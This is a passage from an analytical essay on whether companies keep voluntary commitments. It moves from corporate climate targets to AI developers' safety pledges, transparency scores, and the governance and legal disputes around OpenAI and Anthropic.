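|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

A target counted as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before its target date without having achieved it. In one example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's target for 2020 was missing from the airline's financial statements when that year arrived. Finnair had instead set targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

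Among the companies that dropped a target and whose result Jiang and colleagues could calculate, 63 per cent would have missed it. Some companies may have dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. Only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. The true number of dropped targets is probably higher, because the study left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

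Companies that failed seldom drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve were reporting successes. Only three failures made the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing manufacturer Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Journalists apparently did not discover the others.

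Announcing a target had improved companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings, but missing it had, on average, no significant effect on either, or on share prices or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The exceptions were Kraft Heinz and FedEx, which had been candid about their failures. In the days around the news articles about those failures, their shares fell by about 6 and 4 per cent respectively relative to what the researchers would have expected, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but other companies could easily conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about missed targets.

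A promise that is easy to check can still go unchecked. If news coverage is a rough guide, outsiders noticed 3 of 88 failures. With that detection rate and no false alarms, a company in the detection model would give up at most 2.3 of every 10 units of trust to keep its promise, about the same as the 2.4 for broad benefit. If the disappeared targets also count as broken promises, that maximum falls to 0.6. Making a promise precise therefore gives a company little reason to keep it unless somebody is paying attention when it falls due.

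These companies were also not typical. They had chosen to set targets, had better environmental records than other companies that reported to CDP, and mostly supplied their own figures. Targets have nevertheless become normal among large companies. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) found that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

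### What carries over to AI

| | Precision | Deadline | Outside checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable | Very low | None | None | None |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | High for procedures, low for results | None | None required | Expulsion, but never used |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | High | 2020 | Limited, since most figures came from the companies | None |

None of these promises carried a penalty that companies had reason to fear, so the cases cannot show how much difference such a penalty would make. They do suggest that neither detailed procedures nor precise targets are enough without one.

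Safety frameworks change often, so AI developers could do as Finnair did and replace a commitment with a new one before anyone asks whether they kept the old one. Outsiders can guard against this by saving each version of a framework and treating a replaced promise as unresolved until the developer reports what happened. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce in advance when they will publish their results, as they do with earnings, so that journalists know when to look. An AI developer could include that date in the promise.

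If outsiders criticise only the developers that admit to breaking a promise, they teach the others to say nothing. They should instead list every promise that has fallen due and treat a developer that reports no result at least as harshly as one that admits failure. They should also be wary of crediting a developer just for signing an industry code, since the heaviest polluters were especially likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

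Outsiders have an easier task with AI in some ways, because there are only a few frontier developers and journalists already watch them closely. A single organisation could follow all their promises. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them.

But outsiders have much less data about AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made both members and non-members report their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No equivalent inventory tracks whether AI developers deliver broad benefit. The results of such a study may also come too late. A company that misses an emissions target can usually make up for it later, whereas a developer that breaks a promise about a dangerous model may cause irreversible harm.

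The American nuclear industry may offer a better model. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like frontier AI, the industry had few companies. The institute twice gave its assessments of members to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. However, regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by being careful. AI developers compete fiercely, so a similar body would probably need a stronger regulator behind it.

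## What the public record shows about AI companies' pledges

Researchers who grade AI companies mostly have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves, because they have no data like the chemical industry's emissions reports. The most thorough attempt to grade the companies covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

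### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues graded all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements, which the whole team settled.

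OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score is 52 per cent on the journal's web page but 54 per cent in the abstract of the proceedings version. The individual scores in the paper's table add up to 256 of 480 points, or 53.3 per cent.

The researchers did not sort the commitments by how visible they are, so the right-hand column below is only a rough classification.

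| Commitment | Average score | Would outsiders see a company keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Yes |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | Yes |
| Research societal risks and protect users | 55% | Partly |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% | Partly |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% | Mostly no |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly |
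| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes |
| Keep model weights secure | 23% | No |

The average score for securing model weights, the parameters someone would need to steal to copy a model, is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and introduction but 23 per cent in its table. The difference comes from the software company Palantir. The table gives Palantir full marks by default because it does not seem to develop frontier models, while the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero.

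### What a zero means

A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. It got a zero if the researchers found no such documents or did not find them convincing enough. The researchers did not use leaks or news reports. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept it and published nothing about it.

Salesforce, for example, sells services that detect threats from a company's own staff, but it scored zero for having its own programme to detect them because nothing it published showed that the programme covered its AI systems. Salesforce may well have been protecting those systems. Apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and detailed descriptions of their security could help thieves. But at least one company had satisfied each of the security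 indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

A point does not prove that a company kept its promise either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

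Several companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. The White House text did not settle who was right, and nobody had the job of monitoring compliance.

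The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Unlike King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, this study includes no companies that did not sign and no scores from before the commitments.

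### Do companies keep the promises that others can see?

In the detection model, companies are more likely to keep a promise if outsiders would notice a breach. The scores seem to fit the model. Companies earned 68 per cent of the available points on the three commitments marked "yes" in the table, and 29 per cent on red-teaming and the security of weights. The 68 per cent falls to 58 if we leave out the marking of audio and images, where many companies got points automatically because their models produce neither.

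A study of disclosure would find lower scores for securing model weights even if companies kept all their promises equally well, because private conduct leaves less public evidence. A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promised act is public. A company that offers rewards for reporting flaws has to publicize them, or nobody will claim one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, which is probably more damning than the lower average for weight security.

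The commitment to publish reports allows a better test, because everything in a report is equally visible. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate, but only five reported safety evaluations and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. This difference, which visibility cannot explain, may arise because a description of a model's abilities helps to sell it, whereas a safety evaluation takes work and may contain bad news. That is consistent with the detection model, under which companies break even visible promises if they are too burdensome to keep. Some of the smaller companies may also have thought their models were too weak to need such tests.

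Companies also did better on the parts of a promise that they could satisfy by joining a group. All 16 got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to let the institute test their models.

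### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made another promise, separate from the White House commitments. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (computing power) to this effort. Unlike most of the White House commitments, this one included a number and a time limit.

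OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share of the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

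OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike, who had complained of "struggling for compute", and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work as its models advanced. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

OpenAI's pledge can be read in three ways, so it is unclear how much computing power the team should have received in its first ten months. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and meant to provide 20 of them evenly over four years, the team was due about 4 units in that time. If it meant 20 units every year, the team was due about 17. If it meant to provide 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year, 1 unit would have been enough. One of Kahn's sources mentioned all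 three readings and said nobody ever told the team which was correct.

The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the old total would be only 2 per cent of the new one. A report that the team received 1 or 2 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total was used. To check the pledge, outsiders needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured and how much the team had used, and OpenAI had published neither figure.

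OpenAI could argue that it made the promise to a field of research rather than to one team, so similar work elsewhere in the company counts. It could also argue that the four years do not end until July 2027. These arguments are hard to reconcile with its refusal of the team's requests, but outsiders cannot rule them out. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the total from which the pledged share is calculated and the amount it has spent so far.

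The public learned of the shortfall because staff took the risk of talking. Kahn's sources remained anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such agreements were in force, they made it harder to detect a breach of any promise that only staff could check.

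### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The White House commitments required companies to publish a report on each significant new model they released, including its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report, and people outside the company could see that it was missing.

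Journalists were asking about the report within two weeks. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) when the model became generally available. At the time, anyone could already use the model for free.

Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it contained too little about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google later published a longer technical report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking other commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

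Google and its critics agreed on the dates but not on what the promise required. The White House text covers public releases but sets no deadline for the reports. Under Google's reading, a company could call a model experimental for months while millions of people used it. The critics' reading seems closer to the purpose of the promise, because people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it. Even on that reading, the text does not say how detailed the reports must be. OpenAI's early promise to publish its research had the same gap.

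Public criticism may have had some effect. Google published the first model card about two months before the model became generally available, earlier than it had said it would. The public heard that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power ten months after the team was formed, when OpenAI had already closed it.

### The Seoul commitments and the election accord

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the signatories. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, but France's Mistral and China's Z.ai had not.

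Mistral and Z.ai seem to have faced little consequence for breaking their word. The index also covers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that never signed and have no safety framework. For both safety frameworks and information sharing, its reviewers gave Mistral the same grades as DeepSeek, and Z.ai the same grades as Alibaba Cloud. If outsiders judge companies that break a pledge no more harshly than those that never made one, companies risk nothing by signing.

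It is much harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of the safeguards in its framework, but the institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

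In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting such content and to tell the public about their policies, but they set no targets and appointed nobody to judge the results.

The companies therefore chose their own evidence. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of leading American politicians in the month before the US election. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. These figures are useful, but they do not show whether the companies kept the accord. A count of refusals leaves out the requests that succeeded, and Meta's figure depends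 on what the fact-checkers chose to examine. AI might also have played only a small part in the elections even without the accord.

### Are companies disclosing more?

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index suggests that even the best companies disclose and do too little. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, Google DeepMind and OpenAI got a C, and Meta got a D+. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from a D, while OpenAI fell from a C+ and xAI from a D.

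These grades depend heavily on judgement, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect its own agenda. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a company could have good reasons for declining to do either. The institute acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. The White House scores have the same problem.

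The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by measuring only disclosure. It awards companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House study, so the two projects share some judgements about what counts as adequate evidence.

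The scores from the two editions are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company prepared a report for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Still, several companies in both editions lost points. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Some had stopped disclosing information they used to provide. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

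IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM had scored only 53 per cent on the White House commitments. Openness about a model is different from evidence that a company kept a particular promise. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank.

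Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. An outsider would need the information on usage and economic effects to judge whether a company is keeping a promise of broad benefit.

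## Ownership rules and money as stand-ins for broad benefit

Outsiders who cannot measure what a company does for humanity can still look at who controls it and who receives its profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered rules about ownership or profit as a reason to trust them. These rules stand in for broad benefit, and most are much easier to check than the benefit itself.

### Why a ban on distributing profits reassures people

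The oldest of these rules defines a non-profit, which may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries but may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained the rule's purpose in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A donor who pays a relief organisation to deliver food to a distant famine will never meet the people who need it and cannot tell whether it arrived. If the organisation had owners, they could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money. Under the rule, the people in control gain less by cheating, and Hansmann argued that this is why people who cannot judge what they are paying for often prefer a non-profit.

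In the detection model, the ban reduces the temptation to break a promise but does not help outsiders notice a broken one. Because outsiders have poor evidence about broad benefit, they could get a company to accept a loss of at most 2.4 per period to keep its promise. Owners who lose 3 in profits by keeping the promise would break it, while managers who cannot take those profits might feel a loss of only 1 and would keep it.

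The ban does not stop managers from neglecting the mission out of ambition or bad judgement. It also makes raising money hard, as Hansmann recognised, because a non-profit has no shares to sell. OpenAI ran into this problem within a few years. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how OpenAI kept the non-profit at the top but created for-profit subsidiaries, which sold equity to investors and gave some to employees. The ban still covered the non-profit, but many of the people who did its work could now become rich. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, revealed in court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

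### The profit cap

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns to restore part of the reassurance lost by taking that money. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

Suppose an investor put $10 million into OpenAI and their share of the profits came to $1.5 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion, the cap on their return, and the non-profit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it. Up to the cap, investors had the same reason to want higher profits as the shareholders of any other company.

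The cap was also very high. *Amoral Drift* calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. In May 2026, all of OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

The cap was a number, but it was part of private contracts, so outsiders could not easily follow what happened to it. In court, Elon Musk said it was removed when Microsoft invested in 2023, but *Amoral Drift* still described investors as bound by it two years later. The cap also left out most of what people might mean by benefit. It limited how much money investors could take, but it did not cover harm from OpenAI's products, the prices customers paid, or what the non-profit would do with any money it received.

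### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a rule for the whole industry in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A developer would bind itself in advance to donate a large part of any extremely high profits, defined relative to world economic output. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a clause requires a developer to donate 20 per cent of any annual profits above 1 per cent of that output, or $1 trillion. A developer with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing, while one with profits of $1.5 trillion would owe 20 per cent of $500 billion, or $100 billion.

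Developers might agree to such a clause because it costs them almost nothing unless they succeed on a scale no company has yet reached. But this also means the whole cost would come due when a developer had most to gain by breaking the promise and might be powerful enough to resist a court. The promise would therefore have to be a binding contract from the start, with another party who could sue to enforce it.

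Accountants can measure profit, but a company has some control over how much it reports. A developer that spends all its revenue on new data centres and chips may report little profit while it becomes very powerful. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), for example, cites a filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion but an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A clause based on profit would also apply regardless of how the company earned the money. A developer could keep its promise in full by donating a fifth of its highest profits, even if it had put millions of people out of work.

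### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI gave up capped returns in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. Investors and staff now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

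The change leaves the non-profit richer if OpenAI does fairly well, and possibly much poorer if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose investors had put in $20 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the non-profit received everything above that $2 trillion cap. The table compares this simplified cap with a 26 per cent stake.

| Total value to share out | Non-profit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
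|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would narrow the gap in the bottom row, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. The real caps also varied between investors. But the cap mattered most in the case OpenAI's mission is about, where AGI transforms the economy and its developer earns a large part of the world's income.

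Outsiders can follow the value of the stake fairly well. By 2026 the stake had shrunk to about 22.5 per cent, but it was worth roughly $190 billion at that May's valuation. Outsiders can also count what the Foundation spends. Its first pledge was $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, with no deadline. That would be $5 billion a year if spread over five years, but only $500 million a year over 50 years, which is less than half a per cent of what the stake was worth at the start.

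Neither figure measures whether OpenAI's own products do more good than harm. The stake could even make the Foundation less willing to restrain the company. If a safety measure cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion, at the original valuation, that it could have spent on medical research. Its directors could sincerely believe that humanity would be better off without the measure.

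### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a PBC with a rule about who chooses its directors rather than who gets its money. According to *Amoral Drift*, a special class of shares carries the right to elect three of five directors once the company has raised enough money or enough time has passed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds all of these shares. Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the trustees consult Anthropic when they choose successors and have no financial stake in the company, and that Anthropic announces new trustees publicly.

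Much like Hansmann's ban, the trustees' lack of a stake keeps the people with the final say from profiting if they abandon the mission. Outsiders can count the trustees and the directors they elect, and can notice an empty seat. *Amoral Drift* found that two of the first five trustees had left without being replaced. But outsiders cannot see whether the directors ever vote against a profitable plan, or whether the trustees would remove a director who never did.

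Two further provisions weaken the Trust. Large enough majorities of Anthropic's stockholders can change it, even though it is meant to withstand pressure from them. Anthropic's legal advisers also say that the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce its terms. *Amoral Drift* observes that stockholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but would presumably not sue one who let it make money unsafely. Anthropic has described the Trust as an experiment, and provisions for changing an experiment are reasonable, since a badly designed trust could otherwise paralyse the company. But they let the people who would gain most from weaker safeguards change those safeguards.

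### Who can enforce a mission

The law gives a public official the right to act for humanity, at least when the promise comes from a charity. In WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the Delaware attorney general says that she represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Apart from the attorney general, usually only a charity's own directors can sue to enforce their colleagues' duties. Some states may let donors sue, but *Amoral Drift* notes that Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not.

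Writing about OpenAI soon after Musk first sued it, the law professor Roberto Tallarita considered attorneys general too busy and understaffed to police non-profits. The review of OpenAI's restructuring is partial evidence against this view. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the for-profit business. After a review of more than a year, for which Delaware hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, the non-profit kept control. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists other concessions, such as advance notice of major changes in governance. However, the attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They have much less when a charity drifts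 from its mission without proposing a transaction they could oppose.

The public has even less power over a PBC. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. At OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. If a PBC's shares trade on a stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough. A public offering would let many more investors sue, but customers, displaced workers and everyone else the company affects still could not.

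The OpenAI Foundation easily passes the 2 per cent threshold and has a charitable reason to sue. But most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves. Any shareholder who did sue would also have to overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without conflicts of interest. The rule would probably protect even a director who considered humanity's interests only briefly before choosing profit.

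Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. The company chooses the standards for measuring its progress. Its charter or bylaws can require it to publish the report, report more often or use an outside standard, but Delaware law does not.

### How slow change defeated Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a former donor to enforce OpenAI's mission. In *Musk v. Altman*, filed in August 2024, he claimed that his gifts of $38 million had created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Brockman had breached it to enrich themselves. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award as much as $150 billion to charity. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' messages to one another created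 such a trust.

The two sides disagreed about what the founders had promised. Musk said he had given his money, time and reputation to a non-profit that would develop AI safely for everyone, and his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit permanently. They said Musk knew this, had demanded control of the company, and had stopped funding it when the others refused. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had donated without conditions.

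Tallarita had already doubted that the "founding agreement" was a real contract. Even if it was, OpenAI had promised to share its technology only "when applicable", which left the decision to its board.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to answer the first question on their form, finding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

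Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so the case depended on when the breach happened and when he learned of it. He argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its profit caps, or at least that he had not known of it before then. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Before the trial, the judge had twice refused to end the case on the ground that he sued too late, because the dates were in dispute and the jury had to decide them.

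When an organisation changes in small steps, each of which it can defend, a donor may never find a good time to sue. In 2019, OpenAI could have answered a lawsuit by saying that the non-profit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024, it could answer that the change had begun five years earlier, and a donor who had waited to see where it led risked missing the deadline to sue.

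Musk complained that the judge had given a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That seems wrong, because the dispute was partly about what he knew, and a hidden breach would have helped his case. OpenAI had publicly announced its for-profit arm. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive rather than technical and said that Musk had saved up the claims to use against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent people from saving up claims, and to spare courts from judging old events on faded memories. Still, the verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise.

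Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The trial judge suggested that he would struggle there because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from acting, and California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

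Although the lawsuit failed, it revealed a good deal of evidence. Brockman had to answer questions about a private journal in which he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk. Outsiders also learned the size of his stake and details of other executives' investments. But few people could afford to sue for this kind of information.

### The memorandum with California

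California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained something closer to an enforceable promise when he reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, he agreed not to object, relying on a list of undertakings from OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). Most of these undertakings combine something easy to count with something that depends on judgement.

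| Subject | What someone could count | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directors | Within a year, one more director sits only on the Foundation's board | Whether the Foundation can act independently |
| Public reports | The PBC publishes one at least every year | Whether it demonstrates progress towards the mission |
| Meetings | Senior PBC staff are available every quarter, and a Foundation committee twice a year | Whether the information they give is timely and useful |
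| Major changes | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to them | Whether the notice includes every material fact |
| Training | Directors on both boards attend every year | Whether they put the mission first afterwards |
| Safety decisions | The PBC's charter tells directors to consider only the mission | Whether they really ignored profit |
| Independent directors | They form a majority and are not employees | Whether any relationship could compromise them |
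| Conflicts of interest | Policies and three committees exist | Whether the policies are "robust" |
| Teenagers and others at risk | Nothing specific | Whether OpenAI's measures are adequate |

The memorandum is much stronger than a promise on a website. It names a party who can complain and a court in San Francisco that will settle disputes, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's consent. The attorney general can also hire experts to review major changes and charge the Foundation for their work. The 21-day notice rule partly solves the problem that defeated Musk. It gives each major change a date, so the attorney general could go to court before the change happened instead of arguing years later about when it began. But notice alone does not let the attorney general block a change, and a series of smaller changes might not require notice.

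The public can check only some of the countable terms. Anyone can see whether a report has appeared or who sits on a board, but only OpenAI and the attorney general know whether a meeting took place. The memorandum applies only to the two of them, so an outsider who noticed a breach could do little more than tell the attorney general. The memorandum also sets no penalty for breaking the terms.

The term on safety decisions is the most ambitious. A PBC's directors normally balance profit against public benefit, but on safety and security OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Someone still has to decide which decisions concern safety. If the board releases a model in March instead of waiting until June for more tests, it could describe the choice as commercial. It could also argue that revenue serves the mission, which would let a director favour profit without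 admitting it.

The memorandum also makes OpenAI's safety and security committee a body of the Foundation and confirms that the committee can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe meetings of the PBC's board but may not sit on it. Outsiders can check these rules, but if the committee never stopped a release, they could not tell whether every model had been safe or the committee had been too lenient.

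### A term that OpenAI kept, and its disputed purpose

A year after the agreement, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that grades the company's conduct. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the non-profit "but not the intent".

They were referring mainly to the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. Of the Foundation's 11 directors at that point, only Christiano and Kolter did not also sit on the PBC's board. Two months earlier, OpenAI had appointed two finance executives to both boards. The critics argue that the nine directors who sit on both boards still have to serve the charity and the company's investors at once.

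OpenAI met the numerical requirement. The attorney general asked for one more separate director, and OpenAI appointed one six weeks early. Critics dismiss the appointment as public relations during an uproar over safety, but OpenAI could have met the requirement by choosing someone far less likely to challenge it. Their stronger argument is that two directors cannot outvote nine. But the memorandum does not mention outvoting, so this complaint is as much about what California accepted as about what OpenAI did.

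Even this term, which seems checkable by counting directors, contains an ambiguous word whose meaning could change whether the term was met. It requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the non-profit's board within a year. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer would not be enough. The critics do not read it that way.

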